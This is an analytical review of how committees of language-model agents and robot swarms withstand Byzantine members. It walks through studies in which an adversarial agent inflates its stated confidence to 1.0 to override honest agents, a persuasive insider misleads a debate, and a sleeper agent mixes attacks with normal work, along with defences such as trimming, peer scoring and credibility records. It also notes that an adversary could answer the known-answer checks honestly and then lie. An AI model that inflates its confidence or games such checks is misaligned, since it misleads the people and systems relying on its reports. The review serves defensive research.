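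Karge cites an argument from OpenAI researchers that the overconfidence comes from tests that mark answers only as right or wrong. These tests give no credit for "I don't know", so they reward confident guesses.

### What CP-WBFT does and what its designers claimed

In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed confidence probe-based weighted Byzantine fault tolerance (CP-WBFT), a method that depends much more heavily on confidence than a weighted vote does. Each agent first compares its confidence with its neighbours' and adopts a more confident neighbour's answer. The group then chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence. The number of supporters matters only in a tie.

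The weighted method works much like letting the most confident member decide. On a fully connected network, where every agent communicates with every other, if only one member states a confidence of 1.0, everyone else adopts its answer in the first step.

The method measures confidence in two ways. In the prompt-level version, an agent states its confidence as a number between 0 and 1 with its answer. In the hidden-level version, a small classifier reads the model's internal activations and predicts whether the answer is right. The classifiers that Zheng and colleagues chose predicted this correctly 84% to 95% of the time.

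Zheng and colleagues claimed that CP-WBFT performs well even when six of seven agents (85.7%) are Byzantine. Classical protocols tolerate less than a third. With the hidden-level version on a fully connected network, the agents' average accuracy rose from 14.3%, or one in seven, to 100% on school mathematics problems and on a test of whether models respond appropriately to requests that sound dangerous but may be harmless. One agent was right at the start, and the other six adopted its answer. On a chain, where the answer could reach only the agent's immediate neighbours, average accuracy rose to 43%.

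The prompt-level version did less well. On the fully connected network, it raised accuracy from 70% to 90% on the mathematics problems and from 26% to 30% on the safety test. On a star network with a Byzantine agent at the centre, accuracy on the safety test fell from 17% to 4%.

These Byzantine agents were weaker models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo alongside GPT-4o-mini, that answered normally and gave their own confidence rather than lying. Each test had only ten questions, which Zheng and colleagues had picked because strong models tended to get them right and weak models wrong. The results therefore support a narrower claim, that one good agent can override six poor ones if its confidence is the highest. The same mechanism would let a bad agent override six good ones if it were the most confident.

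### One adversary among seven agents

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested that possibility in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*. Each committee had four agents running a strong model, two running a weaker one, and one adversary. The agents exchanged answers for six rounds. In each round, the adversary stated a confidence of 1.0 and sent a stored answer that a weak model had given to an unrelated query.

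The next table gives the accuracy of the honest agents before and after the exchange on fully connected networks.

| Test | Questions | Strong and weak models | Strong agents | Weak agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, level 4 (competition problems) | 100 | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81% to 50% | 23% to 49% |
| Commonsense170k sample | 30 | GPT-5, GPT-4o | 85% to 17% | 72% to 17% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics contest) | 30 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Qwen3-4B | 78% to 0% | 62% to 0% |
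| MATH-500 | 500 | Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68% to 47% | 44% to 47% |
| Five commonsense benchmarks | Full sets | Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53% to 38% | 50% to 37% |

Strong and weak agents finished with almost the same accuracy because nearly all of them ended up with the same answers. On the two MATH sets, this made the weak agents more accurate, so the committee's average accuracy understates the harm. On the 100 problems, that average fell by only 10 points, while the strong agents' accuracy fell by 31.

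The samples are small, but chance alone can't explain the losses. The standard error is 5 points for an accuracy of 50% on 100 questions and about 7 points for 17% on 30 questions, so differences of a few points between networks could easily be chance. Lee and colleagues' round-by-round figures give the strong agents' final accuracy on the commonsense sample as 13% instead of 17%, a difference of one question.

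Lee and colleagues built a slightly sparser network to limit Byzantine influence, and it usually reduced the damage. The strong agents ended at 18% instead of 0% on AIME 2025, and at 39% instead of 17% on the commonsense sample. On the 100 MATH problems, the sparser network made no clear difference (48% against 50%).

### Why the losses differ so much

The losses were smaller on the larger test sets, at 21 points on MATH-500 and 15 on the five commonsense benchmarks. The tests on those sets used different models, and most of the commonsense questions have only two or four options, so an unrelated answer is sometimes right by luck. These differences, rather than the number of questions, probably explain the smaller losses.

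On those benchmarks, the strong agents fell close to the level of guessing. They ended at 22%, 26% and 32% on three tests where guessing would get about 25%, and at 51% on one with two options. On the remaining benchmark, the yes-or-no test BoolQ, they stayed at 60%. The average drop of 15 points therefore understates the effect on several of the tests, where the agents lost nearly all their advantage over guessing.

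The agents ended at 17% accuracy on the 30-question commonsense sample, well below the roughly 44% expected from random guessing, given the number of options in each question. This is probably because the adversary's stored answers often did not fit the question at all, such as an option number in reply to a true-or-false question. An agent that read the answer before adopting it would have noticed the mismatch.

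Guesses are rarely right on mathematics problems, so the 50% on MATH and 47% on MATH-500 mean that the honest agents often kept or adopted a right answer. They probably stated a confidence of 1.0 on many of these problems. The adversary's 1.0 would then only have tied with theirs, and the number of supporters would have decided the answer. On the harder AIME problems, the honest agents had more reason for doubt, and the adversary won every time.

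If so, the method penalizes honest members for being well calibrated. An agent that states 0.98 because it is right 98% of the time loses to any agent that states 1.0.

### More adversaries and a stronger model

Lee and colleagues also kept the four strong agents and replaced the weak ones, one at a time, with more adversaries. They ran this test on 30 of the MATH problems and counted how often most of the honest agents ended with the right answer.

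| Network | One adversary, two weak agents | Two adversaries, one weak agent | Three adversaries, no weak agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 37% | 43% | 60% |
| Sparser robust network | 40% | 43% | 50% |
| Random | 47% | 40% | 53% |

Three adversaries did not do clearly more harm than one. Committees with three scored somewhat higher, but with 30 problems each score has a standard error of about 9 points, so the increase may be chance. It makes sense that more adversaries did no further harm under CP-WBFT, because once one member has stated the maximum confidence, a second cannot go higher. Removing the weak agents also removed a source of honest but wrong answers.

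Adding honest members did not help either. In a fully connected network of six strong agents, two weak ones and one adversary, a majority of the honest agents answered correctly on only 33% of the same problems. In an equal vote, two more strong members would have reduced the adversary's influence.

A separate test used GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, on problems from the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament. It is not comparable with the main tests because it had four honest agents, three adversaries and no weak agents. Every honest agent answered every problem correctly before the exchange, but afterwards they were right on only 10%. If the committee had ignored confidence and counted the initial answers equally, it would have got every problem right by four votes to three.

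### What the experiments do not separate

Lee and colleagues conclude that self-reported confidence is a point of vulnerability. The rule makes that very plausible, but their experiments do not isolate the effect of confidence. In every run of CP-WBFT, the adversary gave a poor answer with a stated confidence of 1.0. No run paired the same answers with honest confidence or left out the adversary. They also compare CP-WBFT with their own method, Self-Anchored Consensus, in which each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself, but this changes the whole procedure, not just the confidence figures.

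The failure does not require weak agents, since the GPT-5.6 Sol committee had none and still collapsed, but they may have contributed to the losses elsewhere. GPT-3.5 Turbo got only 23% of the MATH problems right, and whenever it was wrong and very confident, it could have led a strong agent with some doubt to adopt its answer. Honest overconfidence can also do damage under this rule, since the fall from 17% to 4% in Zheng and colleagues' safety test happened without any false reports.

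In principle, the adversary's wrong answers would matter much less without the false confidence. If it had stated a confidence of 0.5, it could have converted only agents that were even less sure. The size of the difference depends on the confidence levels that the honest agents state, which vary between models and between easy and hard questions.

The missing experiment would be simple to run. It would keep the same seven agents and stored answers, change only the adversary's stated confidence, and include a committee with no adversary for comparison. That would measure the effect of inflated confidence alone, which the robot experiments also did not measure.

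The results also apply mainly to stated confidence. The hidden-level version needs activations, which a committee cannot read in closed models such as GPT-4o-mini. A committee that could read every member's activations would be harder to deceive, since an adversary could not just report a confidence of 1.0.

### Misleading members who argue

In a debate, an agent that states a confidence of 1.0 does not win automatically, because the other agents also read its reasons. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave one model, the representative, the opinions of five peers and asked it for a final answer. Zero to five of the peers were adversaries instructed to argue for a particular wrong answer. By default, each peer gave a one-sentence reason. The peers did not state numerical confidence.

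A single adversary usually had little effect. On science and engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o's accuracy as the representative was 54% with no adversaries, 51% with one and 48% with two. It fell to 41% with three, when the adversaries became a majority of the peers, and to 20% with five. Qwen2.5 14B, a smaller open model, stayed between 41% and 43% with up to two adversaries, then dropped to 27% with three. The pattern was similar on a test of social bias with o4-mini, a reasoning model, as the representative.

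One adversary did more harm when it wrote more. Ko and colleagues tested this on questions about people of different genders, where the text clearly identified the right person. With one adversary, Qwen2.5 14B was right 81% of the time if the adversary wrote one sentence and 72% if it wrote three paragraphs. A second adversary writing one sentence would have lowered accuracy to 65%. On similar questions about race, the corresponding figures were 91%, 81% and 73%. In both cases, lengthening the argument lowered accuracy a little under 60% as much as adding a second adversary.

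Longer arguments thus had an effect somewhat like that of a higher gain, though a less reliable one. They had almost no effect on Qwen2.5 14B when the text did not contain enough information and the right answer was "unknown".

A more skilful adversary can do far more damage on its own. Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *Persuasion from Within* that one hidden insider lowered accuracy from 69% to 25% in a four-agent debate on MMLU-Pro. Agents trained on examples of the attack largely resisted it.

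*MADBench* (2026) found much less persuasion. When three of five agents colluded on the same wrong answer, they changed the committee's final answer in 28% of cases, but at most 3.3% of the honest agents that started with the right answer switched to a wrong one. The adversaries succeeded mainly through their share of the votes. The large gap between this result and Ju and colleagues' suggests that argument quality matters a great deal, though the studies also had different set-ups.

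Debate can spread errors even when every member is honest. *SLMJury* (2026) had small models judge whether answers were correct. Qwen3-4B alone was right 87.8% of the time, but the best committee combining it with two weaker models was right only 84.5% of the time. When three copies of Qwen3-4B debated and initially disagreed, the other copies' wrong reasoning persuaded a correct copy in 35% to 40% of cases.

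Agreement after a debate is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and Kumar, 2026) compared debate with a control in which each model reconsidered its answer alone for the same number of rounds. Debate was slightly more accurate than an initial majority vote, but it raised the share of questions on which all the models agreed on a wrong answer by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points compared with the control.

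### Where the swarm models carry over

The arithmetic of a single weighted vote is the same for models as for people. CP-WBFT is more like a single vote than a swarm model, even though its agents exchange answers over a network. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the collapse came in the first round, without a slow build-up of followers.

Swarm research suggests studying debates by looking at how an agent responds to disagreement. In Ko and colleagues' tests, the representative Qwen2.5 14B stayed at 99% accuracy on questions about gender where the right answer was "unknown", even when one of its five peers was an adversary. If it had copied one random peer, it would have lost about a fifth of its accuracy. Following the majority would explain this result, but not the one with three adversaries, when the model was still right 94% of the time although most of its peers were wrong. It apparently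 relied on its own reading of the question as well.

Researchers can also directly measure how an agent responds to its peers. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) tells an agent how many of its ten peers have accepted a claim and asks whether it accepts the claim too. In some conditions, the probability of acceptance stayed below one half even when all ten peers had accepted. A response curve measured this way could replace the copying rule in a swarm model, but one curve may not be enough for all claims. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Flash and found that the amount of disagreement needed to change an agent's answer depended on whether it had first said yes or no.

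Swarm models treat loudness and stubbornness as separate traits whose effects multiply, but in a language model the two may go together. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) links a model's internal confidence in its first answer to how often it changes that answer. An overconfident model could therefore both carry more weight and change its answer less often. However, a model's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether it will change its answer. In one comparison in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, stated confidence averaged 97.4% before answers that stayed the same and 96.4% to 96.7% before answers that changed.

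### Where the comparison breaks down

An AI agent can examine a colleague's argument at once, whereas a robot has to travel to a site to check a message about it. This helps protect a committee, but arguments also give a misreporter another way to exaggerate. A designer can cap a robot's signalling rate or an agent's confidence figure, but nobody has an equally simple way to cap how convincing an argument is.

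An agent can also read an argument without weighing it. Batra and colleagues asked models to choose an answer before writing out any reasoning. When one model, Qwen3.5-9B, changed its answer during a debate, this early choice already matched the new answer 65% of the time, compared with 22% when it reflected alone. Many of the changes in debate may therefore be closer to copying than the written reasoning suggests. Models differed in how much their peers' answers and reasoning affected them, and a description of a peer's track record influenced them more than its professional status did.

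In the weighted voter model, exaggeration does not spread because each recruit measures the site for itself. Agents in a debate make no such independent measurement. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found that a model's confidence after discussion fell by 2.9 on the study's scale when none of its peers committed to an answer, but by only 0.3 when six did. A committee that weights votes by confidence stated after a debate may therefore count one agent's firm opinion twice, once in that agent's vote and again in the confidence of the agents that heard it.

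The formula for a zealot's followers also has no obvious equivalent in a committee answering a factual question, because it depends on the quality ratio. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem is not 90% as good as the right one, and how attractive it looks depends on the model that reads it.

The assumption of independent errors is even harder to justify. Four copies of one model have the same training, so they tend to misunderstand the same questions. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging their four judgements reduces random error only as much as averaging 1.6 independent judgements. A lead of four votes to three may rest on less evidence than it appears to, and an argument that misleads one copy may well mislead the others.

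Ko and colleagues found signs that this vulnerability extends to whole model families. With Qwen2.5 14B as the representative, three adversaries running the same model lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro to 31%, while three running the generally more capable GPT-4o lowered it to 35%. Mixing model families can reduce shared errors, and Tillmann notes that in some studies it accounts for most of the gain from using a committee. But confidence figures are hardest to compare in a mixed committee, because each family may exaggerate by a different amount.

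## Weighing members without trusting their own reports

If a committee can't compare its members' confidence figures, it can set their weights by limiting how much one vote counts, having members judge each other's answers, tracking who has been right, inferring who is reliable from who agrees with whom, or penalizing members for losing a vote. Each method relies on an assumption of its own, and a misreporter that knows the method can try to violate that assumption.

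### Limits on weight

Equal votes and the median both remove any benefit from exaggerating, but they ignore real differences in ability. A cap on stated confidence keeps some information about those differences. In the second question for the committee of seven, the six honest supporters of A have a total log-odds weight of 5.08. The misreporter wins the decision for B by claiming a confidence of 0.999, which carries a weight of 6.91. If the committee treats every figure above 0.9 as 0.9, the misreporter's weight falls to ln 9, or 2.20, and A wins easily.

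A weight of 2.20 is still worth about 2.6 honest votes, enough to overturn a four-to-two majority. The next table gives the percentage of questions the committee gets right over a long series. The honest members are right 70% of the time, and the seventh always states 0.99.

| Cap on stated confidence | Seventh member right 55% of the time | Seventh member right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3 | 99.0 |
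| 0.9 | 73.3 | 98.3 |
| 0.8 | 84.6 | 92.8 |

A cap of 0.9 lowers the committee's accuracy by less than one percentage point when the seventh member is a real expert and raises it by 13 points when that member is not. Removing the cap would improve accuracy on average only if at least about 95% of the members who state 0.99 are that accurate. The stricter cap of 0.8 gives the same results here as equal votes, because the seventh member can then only break ties.

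Caps work less well against several misreporters. Two of them at the 0.9 cap have a combined weight of 4.39, enough to outvote five honest members who vote together with a combined weight of 4.24.

Trimming drops the most extreme votes before adding up the rest. If the committee of seven drops one signed vote from each end, it removes the misreporter's −6.91 and one honest +0.85, and the remaining five votes all favour A. The committee has to drop at least as many votes from each end as there are misreporters. With two misreporters and five honest members, dropping one vote from each end leaves one misreporter's −6.91 against a total of +3.39 from four honest members, so B wins.

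### Trimming in a network

In a network, nobody sees all the reports, so each member has to trim the ones it hears. LeBlanc and colleagues (2013) analysed a rule for members that repeatedly average numerical estimates. The designer first chooses F, the largest number of Byzantine neighbours that any honest member might have. In each round, a member discards the F highest values above its own, or all the values above its own if there are fewer than F. It does the same with the F lowest values below its own, then averages the remaining values with its own.

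For example, a robot with an estimate of 0.50 receives 1.00, 0.52, 0.47 and 0.45 from its neighbours. With F = 1, it discards 1.00 and 0.45, and its new estimate is still about 0.50. Plain averaging would raise it to 0.59.

The robot doesn't need to know which neighbour is lying. If a false value above its own remains after trimming, the robot must have discarded F values at least as high. At most F neighbours are Byzantine, and one of them sent the remaining value, so at least one of the discarded values came from an honest neighbour. A liar can therefore only move the estimate within the range of the honest robots' values.

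Trimming also discards honest information, and in a sparse network it may discard too much. LeBlanc and colleagues used r-robustness to express how densely linked the network must be. As Lee and colleagues restate the definition, a network is r-robust if, for every two separate groups of members, at least one group contains a member with r or more neighbours outside that group. A network of two fully connected groups of six, joined by a single link, is only 1-robust. If everyone in one group holds 0 and everyone in the other holds 1, the two members on the link each discard the other's value as extreme, and the groups never agree.

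LeBlanc and colleagues proved that honest members will agree if the network is (2F + 1)-robust. A fully connected group of seven is 4-robust, which is enough for F = 1.

Zhao, Pacheco and colleagues, in *A Generic Framework for Byzantine-tolerant Consensus Achievement in Robot Swarms*, tested a version of trimming on 15 simulated robots looking for a food source. Each robot discarded the five reported positions farthest from its own estimate. One to five malicious robots still increased the average error, even though each robot discarded at least as many reports as there were attackers. This may be because a robot that had not found the food waited until it had heard from at least ten robots, then used the plain average of their reported positions as its starting estimate. False reports could therefore shift that estimate before any trimming began.

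### Fixed weights for kinds of evidence

A committee can also give each kind of evidence a fixed weight. Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, built such a rule into a memory that several AI agents write to. Agents can state their confidence, and the system stores the figure but never uses it. When two claims conflict, each gets a score:

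score = (recency + evidence + trust)/3.

Each part runs from 0 to 1. The evidence part depends on the type of source and its relevance. A database record counts for 0.90, a document for 0.75, and an agent's bare assertion for 0.30. If everything else is equal, a relevant document therefore beats an assertion by 0.15, however sure the agent claims to be. When the scores differ by less than 0.05, the system keeps both claims and leaves the older one in force.

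Jlassi and colleagues compared this rule with keeping the latest claim. On 495 question-answering cases, the rule wrongly overwrote a correct claim 4 times, compared with 54 times when the latest claim was kept. But it settled only 21% of the cases, down from 89%, and settled only 43 correctly, down from about 170. Recency and trust were neutral in this test, so only the evidence types could distinguish the claims.

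On a larger synthetic test in which all three parts varied, the system settled 58% of cases and was right in 69% of those. Relying on the latest claim settled 97% of cases and was right in 59% of those. If unsettled cases count as failures, the system's accuracy was 40%, compared with 57% for the latest claim.

The tests did not include agents that inflated their confidence, but inflated confidence could not have affected the scores. An agent with a valid signing key could still exaggerate by misrepresenting the type of content it submits, as Jlassi and colleagues note. They also note that the fixed weights don't distinguish a good document from a bad one.

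### Members that judge each other's answers

A member can ignore a colleague's confidence and examine the answer, much as a bee inspects a site for herself. Lee and colleagues' method, Self-Anchored Consensus, applies this to committees of language models. It has five steps:

1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1, using a prompt that asks whether the answer is correct.
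2. The agents send their answers, without any confidence figures, to their neighbours.
3. Each agent scores the answers it receives with the same prompt.
4. It considers the answers that scored below its own and discards up to F of the lowest.
5. It writes a new answer after reading the remaining ones and the scores it gave them. It may also keep its old answer.

The agents repeat steps 2 to 5 for six rounds. With F = 3, an agent that gives itself 0.80 and its neighbours 0.90, 0.85, 0.75, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.30 would discard the last three.

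The next table gives the honest agents' accuracy before and after the exchange on fully connected networks. The mix of agents is the same as in the tests of CP-WBFT, which relies on the confidence agents state.

| Test | Strong agents | Weak agents |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, level 4 | 81% to 78% | 26% to 34% |
| Commonsense170k sample | 83% to 82% | 77% to 80% |
| AIME 2025 | 74% to 67% | 67% to 72% |
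| MATH-500 | 68% to 72% | 42% to 55% |
| Five commonsense benchmarks | 53% to 56% | 50% to 50% |

Under CP-WBFT, the strong agents lost between 15 and 78 points. Self-Anchored Consensus also held up when four GPT-5.6 Sol agents faced three adversaries. The four agents' accuracy fell only from 100% to 93%, though they would still have done better without talking at all.

Lee and colleagues tested only one kind of adversary, which replayed stored answers from a weak model. They did not test one that wrote a persuasive wrong argument for the question at hand. The method also needs 91 model calls for seven agents over six rounds, compared with seven for a single vote.

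The mathematical guarantee is that, on an (F + 1)-robust network, every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. But the agent assigns those scores itself, so the guarantee is limited by how well it judges the answers it reads.

Lee and colleagues identify overconfident judges as a key way the method can fail. An agent that is sure of a wrong answer gives low scores to neighbours with the right one, discards them, and stays wrong. Lee and colleagues did not measure how often this happens, but the weak agents' results on the 100 MATH problems suggest that poor judgement is a real obstacle. After six rounds of exchanging answers with four strong agents that were right nearly 80% of the time, the weak agents were right only 34% of the time.

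### Records of past answers

A record of past answers does not depend on a member's ability to judge its colleagues, but someone has to mark the answers. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, give every agent a credibility score that starts at 0.5. After each question, a judge rates the team's answer from −1 to 1 and estimates how much each agent contributed to it. The score then changes according to

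new score = old score × (1 + η × contribution × rating),

where η sets the speed of learning. With η = 0.1, an agent that contributed 0.6 to a completely wrong answer would fall from 0.50 to 0.47. A coordinator uses the scores to weigh the agents' later answers.

The main tests had two honest agents and three adversaries that introduced subtle errors. With teams of Qwen2.5 7B agents, showing the coordinator the scores raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 65% to 75.5%. Accuracy also rose in nearly all the other comparisons, but fell by seven points in one.

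A plain majority vote did better than the credibility scores on GSM8K, even though most of the agents were adversaries. Some adversaries switched to the right answer during the discussion, which helped the majority vote. Ebrahimi and colleagues also suspect that the judge assigned credit wrongly for long chains of reasoning.

The team's accuracy depends heavily on the judge. Replacing GPT-4o mini with the much weaker Llama 3.2 3B cut the Qwen team's accuracy on GSM8K by 54%. Even GPT-4o mini marked answers poorly on a sample of 50 programming problems. A single agent solved 32% before any discussion, while teams with credibility scores solved 16% or 12% after it. Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that a judge good enough to fix this might as well answer the questions itself.

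Even perfect marking can't reveal a member that answers well until an important decision comes up. Suppose the committee of seven estimates each member's accuracy from its record, adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one to avoid infinite weights. After k right answers and no mistakes, a member's estimated odds of being right are k + 1 to 1. A newcomer would need only 161 right answers in a row to outweigh six honest members who each have an accuracy of 0.7, and it could earn them on easy questions. Still, building that record takes time, whereas a member could gain the same influence immediately by inflating its confidence if the committee relied on self-reports.

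*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence against such sleeper agents in teams that write code. Each agent's trust score rises slowly after safe behaviour and falls sharply after unsafe behaviour, and the system replaces any agent whose score drops below 0.3. It blocked 92.4% of attacks on average and wrongly flagged 2.2% of harmless tasks. A stricter system that isolated an agent after a single failed check blocked 94.8% of attacks but wrongly flagged 15.3% of harmless tasks.

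Letting members regain trust can delay the removal of a harmful one, as one of Li and colleagues' case studies illustrates. In a 100-turn run, a sleeper mixed attacks with normal work. Its trust dropped after attacks at turns 7 and 34 but partly recovered each time, and the system did not remove it until turn 69.

The same system does use stated confidence when a jury of trusted agents votes on a suspicious instruction. Each vote has a weight of trust × self-reported confidence, so a juror that states 1.0 counts twice as much as an equally trusted juror that states 0.5. This is far less dangerous than a log-odds weight because the product can't exceed 1, but it still rewards trusted jurors for exaggerating. Li and colleagues assume that most jurors are honest. Their attacks came from the agents writing code, so the results don't measure what an overconfident juror could do.

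### Robots that correct their own confidence

A member can also be sincerely wrong about its own reliability, and its record may help it notice. Chin and Pinciroli (2024), in *Adaptive Self-Calibration for Minimalistic Collective Perception by Imperfect Robot Swarms*, studied robots that estimate what share of a floor is black. Each robot corrects for its sensor's errors using an assumed accuracy, which may be wrong. The weight of its estimate also depends on that assumption. In one example, two robots have the same readings, but the one that assumes an accuracy of 0.95 has over 100 times the weight of the one that assumes 0.55.

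To correct the assumption, a robot compares its estimate with those of its neighbours. If the gap is large relative to the spread among the neighbours, it asks what sensor accuracy would make its own readings fit theirs. When the sensor is equally accurate for both colours, the answer is

accuracy = (s + x − 1)/(2x − 1),

where s is the share of its readings that were black and x is the neighbours' combined estimate. For example, a robot that assumes an accuracy of 0.95 and reads black 53% of the time concludes that about 53% of the floor is black. If its neighbours put the figure at 80%, the formula gives an accuracy of 0.55. The robot then revises its own estimate to 80% and loses nearly all its excess weight.

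In simulations with 20 robots, the correction greatly reduced the harm from wrong assumptions, even when at least half the robots made them. It was less effective when every robot started with a wrong assumption. Chin and Pinciroli warn that the rule promotes conformity, so a swarm can settle on an inaccurate value. The neighbours' combined estimate still gives more weight to robots that assume they have better sensors, so several overconfident robots could pull an accurate one towards their error. A malicious robot could also skip the correction.

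### Inferring reliability from agreement

The robots treat agreement with their neighbours as a sign of accuracy. A committee can do this more systematically without knowing any right answers. If two members answer yes-or-no questions and make independent errors, their rate of agreement, a, depends only on their accuracies, x₁ and x₂:

2a − 1 = (2x₁ − 1)(2x₂ − 1).

Three members with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would agree in pairs 74%, 66% and 62% of the time. The committee can work backwards from those rates, but it finds two solutions, because accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would produce the same rates. To choose between them, the committee has to assume that its members are usually right.

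Ai and colleagues make that assumption and estimate language models' accuracies from patterns of agreement among them, then use those estimates to set the optimal weights. They also propose a rule called Inverse Surprising Popularity, which doesn't use accuracy estimates. For each answer, the rule takes the number of votes received and subtracts the number expected if the other models had answered differently.

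In one example, two models are always right and two guess between two options. When both guessers are wrong, a majority vote is tied at two votes each. Under the rule, the expected count is 1.67 votes for the right answer and 2.33 for the wrong one, because the two reliable models always agree. The right answer wins because it received more votes than expected.

Ai and colleagues combined four models from different developers in 16 ways and tested each combination on three datasets. Weights from one of their two methods of estimating accuracy beat a majority vote in 47 of 48 comparisons, and Inverse Surprising Popularity did so in 46. The gains were modest for the four strongest models. Their accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, rose from 89.3% with a majority vote to 90.4% with the estimated weights, still below the best single model's 91.0%.

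Shared errors weaken these methods. On 13,886 MMLU questions where at least two of the four models picked the same wrong option, a majority vote was right 17% of the time. Using the estimated weights raised this to 25%, no better than guessing among the four options.

Correlated errors can reverse the ranking. Suppose a committee has one expert who is right 99% of the time and six copies of a model that are each right 70% of the time. The copies share most of their errors and agree with each other 90% of the time, but each agrees with the expert only about 70% of the time. The formula would estimate the copies' accuracy at 95% and the expert's at 72%.

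### A council with a few known answers

Testing members on a few questions with known answers removes much of this danger. Stan and Napoletano's method needs about 25. In its council, three language models propose answers, then challenge each other or concede over two more rounds. The method counts how often each member supported or opposed each answer and ignores their arguments. It weights those counts by the log-odds of each member's reliability on the known questions. A member that is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so its support for an answer counts against that answer.

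Stan and Napoletano replaced one or two of the three members with adversaries that argued for wrong answers, including on the known questions. The next table gives the council's accuracy.

| Method | True-or-false claims, one adversary | Two adversaries | MMLU, one adversary | Two adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 57.3% | 36.9% | 67.1% | 43.3% |
| Reliability estimated without known answers | 66.4% | 17.8% | 77.4% | 0.1% |
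| Bayesian council, one reliability per member | 79.4% | 73.4% | 73.3% | 69.8% |
| Bayesian council, full pattern of errors | 81.2% | 89.2% | 75.2% | 72.1% |
| Logistic regression on the same counts | 81.4% | 86.5% | 81.3% | 74.3% |

The second row is expected because the agreement formula has two solutions. Two adversaries that support each other look more reliable than the one honest member, so a council using the method without known answers adopts their view. With known answers, the council can determine which side to believe.

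The method in the fourth row, which also learns which answers a member gives when each option is right, scored 89.2% on the true-or-false claims with two adversaries, up from 75.8% without them. The adversaries proposed wrong answers 87% to 100% of the time, which made them more consistent than the honest members, so their reversed votes were strong evidence of the right answer. An adversary that knew the method could answer the known questions correctly and lie afterwards, and the council would trust it until the next round of checking. Adversaries that kept moving between seats also made it hard to learn whom to distrust.

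Correlated errors cause a different problem. Testing members on questions with known answers would correctly rate each of the six copies at 0.7 and the expert at 0.99, but the log-odds rule would then add up the copies' votes as if they were independent. Their total of 5.08 would exceed the expert's 4.60, although six copies that nearly always agree provide little more evidence than one.

Stan and Napoletano found a version of this problem within single members, whose repeated moves on one question are not independent. Counting each move at full weight made the council far too confident on a set of three-option medical questions. Scaling down the evidence mostly corrected the overconfidence, but it does not show which members share their errors.

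Debate added further correlation because coordinated challenges persuaded some honest members to switch their answers. With two adversaries on the true-or-false claims, the simpler Bayesian council was right 73.6% of the time after the full debate, but 93.3% of the time when it used only the first proposals.

### Making members pay for losing votes

Robot swarms can attach a cost to a report, as long as no robot can tamper with the accounts. A blockchain is one way to prevent this. Each robot keeps a copy of a shared record and runs the same program, called a smart contract, to decide which entries to accept.

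In *Managing Byzantine Robots via Blockchain Technology*, Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo (2018) simulated 20 robots deciding whether a floor that was 66% white had more white or black tiles. Up to nine Byzantine robots always voted for black and reported black's quality as 1.0. A smart contract on the blockchain recorded which colour each robot should support after hearing others, and it permanently excluded any robot that voted for the other colour. It also limited each robot to 50 votes before that robot's next update.

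Without the blockchain, a few Byzantine robots were enough to push the swarm's chance of choosing white below 50%, whether robots copied one neighbour or followed the majority. With the blockchain, that chance stayed above 50% for almost every number of Byzantine robots.

The contract caught these robots because they did not change colour when required, not because they exaggerated. A robot that reported a quality of 1.0 voted about 20 times per round, compared with about 13 for an honest supporter of white and seven for an honest supporter of black. The limit of 50 would rarely have affected any of them. A robot that changed colour when the contract required it, but reported a quality of 1.0 for black whenever it could, would have stayed within the rules.

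A third version of the experiment exposed this weakness. Robots sent their quality estimates as numbers and adopted another robot's opinion only if its estimate was higher than their own. A Byzantine robot with an estimate of 1.0 never had to change its opinion, so its votes always matched the record and the contract never excluded it. The blockchain therefore gave little protection under this rule. In all three versions, it also increased the size of each message from two to four bytes to about 160.

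Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023) added payments in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*. Real and simulated robots sent their estimates of the share of white tiles to a blockchain contract. According to Rocking Robots, the contract rewarded robots for useful information, penalised Byzantine ones until they could no longer take part, and used a manageable amount of computing power and storage.

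Zhao and colleagues' food-finding robots use a more general scheme of this kind. A robot that reports a food source must deposit at least a third of its tokens. Other robots visit the place, make their own deposits, and vote on whether the source is real. Each vote counts in proportion to its deposit, and the winners split the losers' deposits equally. If nine robots outvote three and each has deposited one token, each winner gains a third of a token. A robot that loses five votes in a row keeps at most 13% of its original balance.

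In the tests with 15 robots, up to five malicious ones did not noticeably increase the error of the agreed position. In a longer test, a single malicious robot gradually lost all its tokens, while robots with accurate sensors gained them. The swarm took more measurements than it did with trimming because several robots had to check each report.

The scheme assumes that coordinated attackers never control more than a third of the tokens. With more, they could block decisions by withholding their reports, or push through false decisions. The contract has no way to verify where the food is, so it pays robots for agreeing with the outcome. If most robots share a sensor fault, they are paid for wrong reports that agree with each other.

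### When the confident minority is right

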